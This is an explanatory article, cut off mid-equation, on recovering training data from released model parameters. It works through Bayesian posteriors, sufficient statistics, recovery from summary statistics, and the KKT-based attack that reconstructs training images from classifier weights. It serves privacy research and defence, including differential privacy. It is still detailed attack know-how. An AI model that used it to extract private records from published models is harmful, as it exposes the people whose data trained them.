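# Recovering Training Data from Released Model Parameters, in Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Models

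## What does an attacker hold when a trained model is published?

Training data reconstruction means recovering the records used to train a machine-learning model from the finished model alone. Developers often publish a model but withhold its training data because the data are valuable or private, such as medical files or personal photographs. The published model is a list of numbers produced from the data by a known procedure, and anyone who has the numbers can try to run that procedure backwards. How much information an attacker has depends on how the developer trained the model. Most training produces one list of numbers, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over such lists.

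### From data to parameters

In *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, Wynne (2025) uses a small textbook model that predicts the cognitive test scores of three- and four-year-olds from their mothers' IQ scores. The training set has 434 records, each containing a child's test score and the mother's IQ score. The model is a straight line, and its parameters (also called weights) are the line's intercept and slope, which training adjusts to fit the data.

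"Fits" needs a measure, and the measure is the loss: a number $\ell(\theta, x)$ that grows as the parameters $\theta$ do worse on the record $x$. For a line the usual choice is the squared gap between the predicted score and the real one. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises when that parameter increases a little. Training by gradient descent adds up the gradients over the records, moves every parameter a small step in the downhill direction, and repeats. Many developers also add a regulariser $R(\theta)$, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The procedure aims for

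$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell(\theta, x_n) + R(\theta),$$

and $\theta^*$ is a point estimate: one intercept and one slope here, billions of weights in a large neural network.

Plenty of other lines fit the 434 records almost as well, and a point estimate discards them. Bayesian training keeps them and weights each by its plausibility. The statistician starts from a parameter prior $\pi_0(\theta)$, which states how plausible each setting was before any data came in, and a likelihood $l(\theta, x)$, the probability of the record $x$ if $\theta$ were the truth. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

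$$\pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_N) \;\propto\; \pi_0(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N} l(\theta, x_n).$$

The sign $\propto$ omits a constant, an integral over all possible parameter settings that can rarely be computed outside simple cases. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing it. In its basic form, the sampler proposes a random move from its current parameter setting and accepts or rejects the move by comparing the posterior at the two settings, so the unknown constant cancels. After a long enough run, it has visited each region roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability, and the settings it visited serve as posterior draws. Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *posteriordb*, note that the method takes a lot of computation and that approximations requiring less often bias the answer.

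The two ways of training are closer than they look. Take the negative logarithm of the posterior and the product turns into a sum:

$$-\log \pi(\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl[-\log l(\theta, x_n)\bigr] - \log \pi_0(\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

This has the same form as the quantity that ordinary training minimises. The loss corresponds to a negative log-likelihood and the regulariser to a negative log-prior. Squared error corresponds to assuming that scores scatter around the line in a bell curve of fixed width. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A penalty on the squared size of the weights matches a bell-curve prior centred on zero. Under this interpretation, ordinary training looks for the highest point of the posterior, while Bayesian training estimates the whole distribution.

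A point estimate alone does not fix the width of the posterior around it. Multiplying the loss and the regulariser by ten does not move the minimum, but it makes the matching posterior far narrower. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) handles this with a temperature $T$. The paper assumes that training produces parameters with probability proportional to $\exp\bigl(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_n \ell(\theta, x_n)\bigr)$, where the loss includes any regulariser. At $T=1$ this distribution is the Bayesian posterior, and as $T$ approaches zero it shrinks to the point estimate.

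### What developers release, and what the attacker can do with it

Ordinary models are usually released as open weights, which means the point estimate together with code for the architecture. The architecture is the arithmetic that turns an input and the parameters into an output. One of Wynne's examples is ResNet, a standard image classifier.

One example of a Bayesian release is posteriordb, a public database that Magnusson and colleagues built for testing inference software. They counted 147 posteriors in it, 46 of which had reference draws, and they require at least 10,000 nearly independent draws for each. The database includes the child-score model, whose Bayesian version has a third parameter, the spread of scores around the line. Its release therefore contains at least 30,000 numbers computed from data on 434 mothers and children. posteriordb also publishes the datasets, so an attacker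 would gain nothing by recovering them, but this makes it useful for testing attacks because the results can be checked against the real data. Unlike weights, which come from networks of every size, draws of this quality come mostly from small statistical models. Magnusson and colleagues list Bayesian neural networks among the models for which reference draws were impossible or impractical to compute.

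Wynne assumes that the attacker on a non-Bayesian model knows the trained parameters, the architecture, the loss and the regulariser. With a Bayesian model, the attacker knows the likelihood, the parameter prior and a set of posterior draws. In both cases the attacker can compute gradients and knows the format of a record, but has no sample of similar data and does not know how many records the model was trained on.

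This threat model gives the attacker the loss and the regulariser, which are not in a bare weights file and have to be found in the training code or an accompanying paper. However, it leaves out what an attacker may already know about the data. Somebody who attacks a face recogniser, for example, knows at least that the data were faces. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, express such knowledge as a data prior, a probability distribution from which the unknown record is drawn. Their attacker, called an informed attacker, also knows every other record in the training set and is therefore much stronger than Wynne's.

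An attacker who holds a model's parameters and architecture has white-box access. With query access (or black-box access), the model stays on the developer's server, and the attacker sends inputs and reads the answers. Sablayrolles and colleagues distinguish the forms an answer can take: only the chosen class, the loss on the correct label, or the model's full response over all classes. White-box access includes all of these, because anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machine, unobserved and as often as they like. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) sets white-box attacks aside as often unfeasible, on the grounds that real attackers usually have only queries. That reasoning is fair for a hosted service but doesn't apply once the developer has published the weights. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* (short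 for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey), add that a model shipped inside an app on customers' devices also gives attackers white-box access.

### What the attacker wants to learn

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training set. The answer is often harmless, but if everyone in the training set had a certain disease, learning that a person was in it reveals their diagnosis. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (Lassila, Östman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the European Data Protection Board cites these attacks in its guidance on when a model counts as anonymous.

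In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a training record, such as a patient's age and postcode, and wants the rest, such as the diagnosis. In data reconstruction, the attacker may start with no record. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, distinguish reconstruction, which is a search problem, from membership inference, which is a decision problem.

In principle, a good enough membership test solves all of these, as Domingo-Ferrer (2025) explains in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* To infer an attribute, the attacker tests the record once with each possible value filled in. To reconstruct a table, the attacker tests every possible row. If the mothers' and children's scores each took a hundred values, there would be 10,000 candidate pairs. A computer could test these quickly, but a test that wrongly accepts one candidate in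 a hundred would add nearly a hundred false records to at most 434 true ones. Domingo-Ferrer puts the limit of exhaustive search at around 64 bits of information per record, and a photograph carries far more. Most reconstruction attacks therefore start from a rough candidate and improve it step by step with gradients, much as training improves parameters.

Domingo-Ferrer also doubts that membership tests reveal much in practice. If the training set covers only part of a population, a match may belong to someone else with the same known details, so the person concerned can plausibly deny having been in the data. This limits an attacker who knows only a few fields, such as age, job and postcode. The limit is weaker when the attacker holds the complete record, as the standard formal definition of membership inference assumes, and weaker still when the record is a photograph that could not match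 anyone else.

Reconstruction can be exact or partial, and "partial" has several meanings that should be kept separate. Domingo-Ferrer uses it for recovering only some rows of a table. Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, count a recovered image as a success if it lies within a chosen distance $\delta$ of the original (unrelated to the $\delta$ of differential privacy, below), so every record could come back slightly blurred. Wynne's definition is looser. The attacker builds pseudo-data, a set of weighted candidate records, and aims to make it resemble the training set as a whole. Exact recovery is the special case in which the two coincide. By this standard, an attacker who gets plausible cats and dogs out of a pet classifier, none of them a real training image, has made some progress, though most people whose photographs were in the data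 would not call that a leak of their photographs. Wen and colleagues found no agreed definition, so a claim that an attack "reconstructs training data" means little unless it specifies which definition it uses.

A success rate also needs a baseline. If 90% of patients share an attribute, an attacker can guess it correctly 90% of the time without the model. Salem and colleagues measure the attacker's advantage as $(p-G)/(1-G)$, where $p$ is the success rate with the model and $G$ is the rate without it. In this example, an attacker who is right 95% of the time with the model has an advantage of 0.5.

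### Three uses of the word "Bayesian"

A paper with "Bayesian" in its title may not involve Bayesian models. Bayes' rule is a general tool for reasoning about an unknown, and papers on these attacks apply it to different unknowns.

In a Bayesian target model, the unknown is the parameters $\theta$. The developer computes a posterior over $\theta$ and publishes either the posterior or draws from it. Wynne attacks such draws and presents the attack as the first of its kind.

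An attacker can also apply Bayesian reasoning to the data. Balunović and colleagues study federated learning, in which many devices train one model together and send gradients to a server instead of their data. An attacker who sees a gradient $g$ scores a candidate input $x$ by $p(g \mid x)\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the data prior. The network has a single set of weights, so only the attack is Bayesian. Several earlier attacks are special cases of this method. For example, if the attacker treats all inputs as equally likely and assumes Gaussian noise on the gradient, the best guess is the input whose gradient is closest to the observed one, which is the input an older attack looked for.

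Finally, the unknown can be whether a given record was in the training set. Sablayrolles and colleagues derive the probability that it was, given the trained parameters. A test that applies a threshold to this probability is "Bayes-optimal", meaning that no other test does better on average if the assumptions about training hold. Nobody can compute the probability exactly for a neural network, so Lassila and colleagues approximate it, and they too run their tests on ordinary networks. Balunović and colleagues use the same label, "Bayes optimal", for their reconstruction attacker.

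### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure, not about any particular model that comes out of it. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. In the form that Hayes and colleagues give, $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

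$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta.$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ caps how much more likely one person's record can make any outcome, and $\delta$ allows a small excess over that cap. The guarantee is called "pure" when $\delta=0$ and "approximate" otherwise. Hayes and colleagues put meaningful protection against membership inference at $\varepsilon$ of about 1, a factor of roughly 2.7, with $\delta$ no larger than one divided by the number of records. Sablayrolles and colleagues show that, under the pure guarantee, an attacker can raise the probability of membership by at most $\varepsilon/4$. An attacker who starts at 50% therefore ends no higher than 75% when $\varepsilon=1$, and no higher than 50.25% when $\varepsilon=0.01$. The guarantee usually reduces accuracy, because the standard way to obtain it for a neural network is to limit each record's influence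 on the gradients and add noise during training.

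## How much about the data can parameters determine?

Different training sets can produce the same parameters, in which case no attack on the parameters can tell the sets apart. In Wynne's example, fitting a straight line to the points (0,0) and (1,1) gives $f(x)=x$, and so does fitting one to (1,1) and (2,2). An attacker with the line, the training code and unlimited computing power still cannot work out which pair the developer used. Other points on the line give the same fit, and so do some sets of points off it. For example, the best-fitting line for (0,1), (0,−1), (1,2) and (1,0) is also $f(x)=x$.

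Statisticians describe the part of the data that does reach the parameters with sufficient statistics. A statistic $T(X)$ is any summary of a dataset $X$. It is sufficient for a model if the likelihood of the whole dataset splits into two factors,

$$\prod_{n=1}^{N} l(\theta,x_n) = h(X)\,g(T(X),\theta),$$

where the factor containing the parameters depends on the data only through $T(X)$. In Bayes' rule $h(X)$ is a constant and cancels, so the posterior depends on the data only through $T(X)$. The Bayesian definition of sufficiency starts from that property: under every parameter prior, $T(X)$ must lead to the same posterior as the full data. The two definitions agree for the models in this section. Gradient descent works with derivatives of the log-likelihood with respect to $\theta$, and $h(X)$ drops out of those too. If every training step uses all the records, the point estimate therefore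 also depends on the data only through $T(X)$.

The full dataset is always sufficient, so the useful summary is the minimal sufficient statistic, which can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. An attacker who has the exact posterior can find it by dividing the posterior by the parameter prior. This leaves the likelihood, up to a constant factor, and two datasets share that function only if their minimal sufficient statistics are equal. Conversely, *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user could generate any number of posterior draws from estimates of the sufficient statistics. In practice, developers publish a finite number of draws, which only approximate the posterior, and a later section deals with the resulting error.

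### The mean of three numbers

Suppose the data are 2, 4 and 9, and the model treats each as an unknown mean $\theta$ plus bell-curve noise of variance 1. The parameter prior is a standard normal distribution. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

$$\pi(\theta\mid X)\;\propto\; e^{-\theta^2/2}\prod_{n=1}^{N}e^{-(x_n-\theta)^2/2}\;\propto\;\exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{N+1}{2}\,\theta^2+\theta\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n\Bigr).$$

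The posterior is a normal distribution with mean $\sum x_n/(N+1)$ and variance $1/(N+1)$, here 3.75 and 0.25. From the variance, the attacker can work out that $N+1=1/0.25=4$, so there were three records, and their sum was $4\times 3.75=15$.

The attacker can recover only the number of records and their sum. The datasets {5, 5, 5} and {−100, 15, 100} also have three records and a sum of 15, so they produce the same posterior. Their different scatter doesn't affect the posterior's width, which depends only on the number of records because the developer fixed the noise at 1 in advance. A single pseudo-record of 5 with a weight of 3 also reproduces the posterior exactly, so an attack that returned it would pass every check available to the attacker.

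Ordinary training without a regulariser gives the sample mean, 5, which could come from any number of records and so from many different sums. Training with the regulariser that matches the prior gives 3.75. This provides one equation in two unknowns, the number of records and their sum, so three records with a sum of 15 fit, as do seven with a sum of 30.

In this model, the only information the posterior adds to the point estimate is the number of records, which is often public. Chen and colleagues treat it as public in their privacy analysis. Someone who knows there were three records can multiply the sample mean by three and also get 15. The sum is more useful to an attacker who already knows some of the records and can subtract them, and a later section covers this case.

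### Three numbers or six in a regression

The gap is wider in the model of children's test scores. Let $s$ be a mother's IQ score, $y$ her child's score, $a$ the intercept, $b$ the slope and $\sigma$ the spread of scores around the line. Expanding the squares in the log-likelihood gives

$$-N\log\sigma-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Bigl[\sum y^2-2a\sum y-2b\sum sy+Na^2+2ab\sum s+b^2\sum s^2\Bigr]+\text{constant}.$$

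The data enter through six numbers: $N$, $\sum s$, $\sum s^2$, $\sum y$, $\sum sy$ and $\sum y^2$. An attacker with the exact posterior can subtract the log-prior from its logarithm to get the value of this expression, up to a constant, at every setting of $a$, $b$ and $\sigma$. Each of the six numbers multiplies a different function of the parameters, such as $ab/\sigma^2$ or $b^2/\sigma^2$, and a change in one can't be offset by changes in the others, so only one set of six values fits. Wynne proves the same result differently, and a later section describes how Wynne's attack estimates these sums numerically.

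The point estimate consists of three numbers:

$$\hat b=\frac{N\sum sy-\sum s\sum y}{N\sum s^2-(\sum s)^2},\qquad \hat a=\frac{\sum y-\hat b\sum s}{N},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1N\sum(y-\hat a-\hat b s)^2.$$

Entering every record twice doubles all six sums but leaves these three estimates unchanged, so they do not reveal $N$. They also reveal nothing about the mean or spread of the mothers' IQ scores. To see this, take any three or more IQ scores that are not all equal and put each child's score on the fitted line. Then shift the children's scores by amounts that sum to zero, are uncorrelated with the IQ scores and have a mean square of $\hat\sigma^2$. Training on this invented dataset gives the same three estimates.

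The posterior fixes the mean and variance of the mothers' scores and of the children's scores. For 434 families this is a small leak, since researchers often publish such figures. But the posterior fixes more numbers than a point estimate contains, and the difference grows with the number of inputs. *PROBES* (2026), a paper on private regression, lists the sums that least-squares fitting uses for any number of inputs: the record count, each variable's total and sum of squares, and the sum of products for each pair of variables. With ten inputs and unknown noise, the point estimate has 12 numbers and the exact posterior fixes 78.

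For very small datasets, six numbers can be enough to recover everything. Wynne's two pairs of points show this.

| | {(0,0), (1,1)} | {(1,1), (2,2)} |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted intercept, slope, spread | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $N$ | 2 | 2 |
| $\sum s$ | 1 | 3 |
| $\sum s^2$ | 1 | 5 |
| $\sum y$ | 1 | 3 |
| $\sum sy$ | 1 | 5 |
| $\sum y^2$ | 1 | 5 |

In the first column, the two inputs sum to 1 and their squares also sum to 1, so their product is zero and the inputs are 0 and 1. Since $\sum sy=1$, the output at input 1 is 1, and since $\sum y=1$, the other output is 0. Each dataset can be fully recovered from its exact posterior under a Bayesian version of the same line, even though no attack on the point estimate can tell the two apart.

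A developer can reveal just as much about the data without any Bayesian training. Statistical software usually reports a covariance matrix for the estimated coefficients, which measures their uncertainty. In ordinary linear regression it equals $\hat\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the table of inputs with a column of ones for the intercept. Inverting this matrix and multiplying by $\hat\sigma^2$ recovers $N$, $\sum s$ and $\sum s^2$, and the other three sums follow from the estimates. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) states that hospitals reduce the risk of reconstruction when they share estimates and covariance matrices instead of the sums themselves. That may hold for more complicated models, but in ordinary linear regression with a published $\hat\sigma$, the two releases contain the same information.

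### Rotating the data

The six sums have a compact form that shows what they leave open. Write the training set as a table $D$ with one row per family and three columns: a 1, the mother's score and the child's score. Multiplying two columns entry by entry and adding up the results gives one of the six numbers, and the Gram matrix $D^\top D$ collects them all. Now treat each column as an arrow in $N$-dimensional space and turn all three arrows together. Such a rotation or reflection is an orthogonal transformation, a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q=I$, and it leaves the Gram matrix alone:

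$$(QD)^\top(QD)=D^\top Q^\top Q D=D^\top D.$$

Conversely, any two tables with the same number of rows and the same Gram matrix differ by an orthogonal transformation. The attacker knows that the first column is all ones, which rules out transformations that would change it. But with 434 families, the attacker still has only five equations for 868 unknown scores.

If the data are 2, 4 and 9 and the developer estimates the noise instead of fixing it at 1, the posterior determines both the sum, 15, and the sum of squares, $4+16+81=101$. In three-dimensional space, the points whose coordinates sum to 15 form a plane, the points whose squared coordinates sum to 101 form a sphere, and the two meet in a circle. A quarter-turn around the circle takes (2, 4, 9) to about (7.89, 0.96, 6.15), which would produce the same posterior.

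Every value on this circle lies between about 0.8 and 9.2, so the attacker at least learns a range for each record. This range soon becomes too wide to be useful as the number of records grows. With $N$ records, one value can lie up to $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean, which is nearly 21 for 434 families.

Some statisticians have used rotation to protect data. *Compressed Regression* (2007) describes a scheme that randomly rotates a dataset. Other people can still run regressions on the rotated data because the rotation preserves the sufficient statistics of a Gaussian model. According to the paper, the only privacy argument given for a related scheme was that the attacker has fewer equations than unknowns. This is weak protection if the attacker knows what values the data can take.

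### Whole numbers and known bounds

If the three numbers on the circle are whole numbers, they must be either {2, 4, 9} or {1, 6, 8}, in some order. An attacker who also knows that no value is below 2 can tell that the data are 2, 4 and 9.

*Recovering data from summary statistics* (Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, 2018) presents SPRITE, a tool that automates this kind of search to catch errors in published research. The user enters a mean, a standard deviation, a sample size and the lowest and highest possible values. SPRITE starts from a random sample with the right mean, then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another until the standard deviation matches. For questionnaire answers on a scale of 1 to 7 from fewer than a thousand people, it typically finds many different samples within seconds. Heathers and colleagues warn that the original may not be among them. An attacker, too, usually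 ends up with many candidate samples and no way to choose between them.

Yes/no data narrow the list of possible datasets much further. Hanada and colleagues give the example of a clinic with three patients in a public dataset of COVID-19 tests, which records whether each patient tested positive, was male and used drive-through testing. The Gram matrix shows one positive patient, one male patient, no drive-through tests and nobody who was both positive and male. Only one table fits, apart from the order of its rows: a woman who tested positive, a woman who tested negative and a man who tested negative. Someone who knows the three patients' identities and sexes would have an even chance of guessing which woman tested positive. A quarter of the 70 sites in the dataset had four patients or fewer.

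With three yes/no columns and a known number of rows, the Gram matrix determines any table of three rows or fewer. Ambiguity first appears at four rows, because the rows 000, 011, 101 and 110 have the same column totals and pairwise counts as 111, 100, 010 and 001. Any two three-column tables with the same row count and Gram matrix differ only by exchanging these two groups one or more times. More columns allow many more exchanges. Ten columns allow 1,024 different rows, but the row count and the Gram matrix supply only 56 numbers.

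Hanada and colleagues tested recovery on random tables with 2 to 20 rows and 3, 5 or 10 columns. Without added noise, the recovery rate was high, particularly for tables with few rows. *GLM Inference with AI-Generated Synthetic Data Using Misspecified Linear Regression* (2025) describes recovering an original record as generally infeasible when records far outnumber columns. The two findings are compatible, since which one applies depends on the number of records per release.

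An attacker who cannot recover the whole table may still be certain about part of it. *Generate-then-Verify* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that generates claims about the data, then checks whether each claim holds in every dataset that matches the published statistics. On housing records from the US census, the attack found claims that passed this check even when the published statistics were sparse. In the small example, exactly one value is below 3 and exactly one is above 7, whether the data are {2, 4, 9} or {1, 6, 8}. If values above 7 mark a disease, the attacker knows that exactly one person has it.

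### Richer models fix more

A quadratic regression, $y=a+bs+cs^2$ plus noise, uses more of the data than a straight-line regression does. Wynne shows that its posterior determines the sums of the inputs' first four powers, as well as $\sum y$, $\sum sy$ and $\sum s^2y$. Provost, Ahmed and Yang (2024) prove in *On Retrieving Multivariate Data Sets from Their Moments* that the first $n$ power sums of $n$ numbers determine the numbers, and that $n$ further sums involving $y$ determine each input's output if the inputs are all different.

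One of their examples has the records (1,7), (2,2) and (5,3). The inputs sum to 8, their squares to 30 and their cubes to 134. Standard identities turn these sums into the coefficients of a polynomial whose roots are the inputs:

$$x^3-8x^2+17x-10=0,$$

with roots 1, 2 and 5. The three sums involving $y$ are 12, 26 and 90, which gives three linear equations for the three outputs, and solving them yields 7, 2 and 3. The exact posterior of a quadratic regression therefore determines three records with distinct inputs completely. The point estimate is only the parabola through the three points, and any other three points on that parabola would have produced it.

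The same argument shows that the exact posterior of a polynomial regression with $k \geq 2$ coefficients determines $k$ records with distinct inputs. Determining 434 records this way would take 434 coefficients and sums of 434th powers. Provost and colleagues use exact fractions to avoid losing precision, but an attacker who estimates the sums from posterior draws cannot do this.

In all the models above, the sufficient statistic stays the same size however many records the developer adds. Neural networks generally have no such fixed-size summary, so their form does not guarantee that an exact posterior would hide individual records. Wynne observes that researchers usually blame the reconstruction method when an attack fails to recover the training data, although the model may be the cause. For a straight line fitted to 434 families, the model is provably the cause, because a better attack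 would recover no more than the sums. For a neural network, a failed attack alone does not show whether the records are missing from the weights or the attacker searched badly.

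## How is training data reconstructed from one set of weights?

Attackers can recover individual training records from the weights of some neural networks. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) recovered dozens of photographs from the weights of a small image classifier, without using any similar data and assuming only that pixel values lie in a known range. The attack is based on an equation that expresses the trained weights as a sum with one term per training record. Most later attacks use some form of this equation.

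### Where the equation comes from

The attack applies to a network that sorts records into two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The network turns a record $x$ into a single number $f(\theta,x)$, and the sign of that number is its answer. The product $q_n=y_nf(\theta,x_n)$, the signed output, is positive if the network classifies record $n$ correctly, and it grows with the network's confidence. Training minimises the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, which is $\log(1+e^{-q_n})$ for each record. Differentiating this loss shows that gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

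$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{1+e^{q_n}}\;y_n\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_n).$$

Each step therefore sums one gradient per record, weighted by the fraction in front of it. For a confident answer, this fraction is close to $e^{-q_n}$, so a record with a signed output of 10 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a signed output of 20. Once all the answers are correct, larger outputs still lower the loss, so the weights keep growing, but their direction converges. Late in training, almost all the change in the weights comes from the records with the smallest signed outputs, and the starting weights become negligible compared with what training has added.

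Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved a precise version of this for homogeneous networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. In a three-layer network, for example, doubling the weights multiplies the output by eight. Haim and colleagues note that this covers essentially all fully connected and convolutional networks built on ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The exceptions are networks with skip connections, or with biases (added constants) after the first layer. The theorem also assumes infinitesimally small training steps and a moment at which the network classifies every record correctly. The direction of the weights then converges to a stationary point of the problem

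$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_nf(\theta,x_n)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } n.$$

For a homogeneous network, finding the smallest weights that keep every signed output at 1 or above is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and making the smallest signed output as large as possible. The smallest signed output is called the margin, so this is known as the "maximum-margin problem". Gradient descent tends to reach maximum-margin solutions even though many other weights would classify the records correctly and the loss has no term for the margin. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias.

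A stationary point of a constrained problem satisfies a standard set of equations, the KKT conditions (after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker). Besides the constraints themselves, they require

$$\theta=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\lambda_n\,y_n\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_n),\qquad \lambda_n\ge 0,\qquad \lambda_n=0\ \text{ unless }\ y_nf(\theta,x_n)=1.$$

The numbers $\lambda_n$ are called multipliers. Only records on the margin, meaning those with a signed output of exactly 1, can have a multiplier above zero. The weights are therefore a non-negative combination of the gradients at these records.

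A classifier with two weights shows how this works. Let $f=\theta_1s+\theta_2t$ for a record $(s,t)$, so that the gradient is the record itself. Suppose the training set contains (2,0) with label +1, (0,−1) with label −1, and (3,2) with label +1. The constraints are $2\theta_1\ge1$, $\theta_2\ge1$ and $3\theta_1+2\theta_2\ge1$, and the smallest weights that satisfy them are $(0.5,\,1)$. The signed outputs are 1, 1 and 3.5, and the multipliers are 0.25, 1 and 0:

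$$(0.5,\,1)=0.25\,(2,0)-1\,(0,-1).$$

Training would have ended in the same direction if the third record had been (30,7) or had been missing. An attacker who relies on this equation therefore cannot recover records that the network classifies with more than the minimum confidence, however good the search is.

### Running the equation backwards

The attacker knows $\theta$ and can compute the gradient of $f$ at any input, which leaves the records and the multipliers as the unknowns. Haim and colleagues start from $M$ candidate records $\hat x_m$ filled with random noise, give half of them the label +1 and half −1, and draw random multipliers. They then adjust candidates and multipliers together by gradient descent to minimise

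$$\alpha_1\Bigl\|\theta-\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lambda_m y_m\nabla_\theta f(\theta,\hat x_m)\Bigr\|^2+\alpha_2\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max(-\lambda_m,0)+\alpha_3\,L_{\text{prior}}(\hat x_1,\dots,\hat x_M).$$

The first term measures how poorly the candidates explain the weights. The second penalises negative multipliers, and the third encodes the attacker's prior knowledge of the data. For images, this term penalised only pixel values outside the range −1 to 1. The constants $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$ were 1, 5 and 1.

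The attacker needs only an upper limit on the number of training records. With at least twice as many candidates as records, there are enough candidates of each label however the real labels split. Surplus candidates can end up as duplicates or with a multiplier of zero. The objective leaves out the condition that margin records have a signed output of exactly 1, because the attacker doesn't know the margin's actual value. Real weights point roughly in the direction of the ideal solution but have a different length. The sum over gradients holds at any length, since the multipliers can be rescaled to compensate.

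The derivative of ReLU is a step, flat on both sides, so it gives the search no gradient to follow. Haim and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth curve during the attack, without changing the network's outputs.

### How many records can the weights hold?

The first term of the objective is zero only if an equation holds for every parameter. Each candidate adds one unknown for each pixel and one for its multiplier. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that recovery is impossible in general when there are more unknowns than equations.

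Images in MNIST, a standard test collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels. A two-layer network that reads them with 1,000 hidden neurons has 784,000 first-layer weights, 1,000 biases and 1,000 output weights, for a total of 786,000 parameters. Each candidate has 785 unknowns, so the equations can determine about 1,000 candidates at most. An attacker who uses two candidates per record reaches that limit with 500 records.

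The count is an upper bound, and the real capacity can be far lower because some equations can be redundant. For example, the two-weight classifier above would have had the same weights if its training set had been the single record (0.4, 0.8) with label +1. Similarly, Shen and colleagues show that the KKT conditions of a two-layer linear network of any width determine only the sum $\sum_n\lambda_ny_nx_n$. If the hidden neurons square their inputs, the conditions determine only a weighted version of the sums of squares and products from the previous section.

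With cubes or higher powers, however, Shen and colleagues prove that the conditions almost always determine every record with a non-zero multiplier. They assume independent records of equal length and a sufficiently wide network. For cubes and 784 pixels, their proof requires at least 307,720 hidden neurons, but the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked had at most 1,000 in any hidden layer. Those networks also used ReLU, which is not a polynomial, so the proof does not cover them. Haim and colleagues write that they do not fully understand why their search finds real training images when other solutions may exist. The next section covers this question.

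### The first recovered images

The main experiments in 2022 used two networks, each with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained on 500 images. One separated animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, and the other separated odd from even digits in MNIST. Training ran for a million passes over the data. The CIFAR-10 network classified 77.6% of new images correctly and the MNIST network 88.0%, so both had learned to generalise, not only to fit their training images.

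One run of the attack took about half an hour on one graphics processor. Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times with different settings, pooled the candidates and matched each training image to the nearest candidates. The 45 best matches from each network were slightly noisy but clearly the same pictures. *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later put the number of CIFAR-10 images recovered at about 50 of the 500. The training images that were reconstructed well lay on the margin, as the theory predicts.

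Older techniques did much worse on the same networks. Model inversion, which searches for the input that produces the most extreme output, returned blurred mixtures typical of a class. Displaying the first layer's weights as pictures revealed at most three or four pictures that resembled a training image.

The animal-and-vehicle network had about 4.07 million parameters, which gave enough equations for roughly 1,300 candidates. The attack used 1,000, so its failure to recover the other 450 photographs was not due to a shortage of equations. Many of those photographs were off the margin, and the search is hard.

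The attack still worked despite some departures from the theory, namely 10,000 training passes instead of a million, small training batches, and biases in every hidden layer. It was much more sensitive to the size of the first layer's starting weights. Haim and colleagues had made these far smaller than usual, and with ordinary starting weights they got poorer images, even from training sets of 10 and 50. The attack failed on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image and are more commonly used for photographs.

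### Several classes, other losses and weight decay

A year later, many of the same researchers removed several of these restrictions in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023). They first extended the attack to networks that choose among several classes. For these networks, the theory gives each record a separate multiplier for every wrong class, and an attack built directly on this failed. The attack worked once they replaced $y_nf$ with the gap between the output for the correct class and the highest output among the wrong ones, which needs only one multiplier per record.

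A reconstruction counted as good if it scored at least 0.4 on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the patterns of light and dark in two pictures and gives identical pictures a score of 1. The attack recovered 101 of 500 CIFAR-10 images when the network had learned ten classes and 40 of 500 when it had learned two, probably because more classes mean more boundaries, which puts more records on the margin. However, the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly.

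Their second extension does not need the maximum-margin theory. Many developers train with weight decay, the penalty on the squared size of the weights that corresponds to a bell-curve parameter prior. Write the penalty as $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta\|^2$. When training has converged, the gradient of the total loss is zero, and rearranging gives

$$\theta=-\frac1\mu\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial\ell_n}{\partial f}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta,x_n),$$

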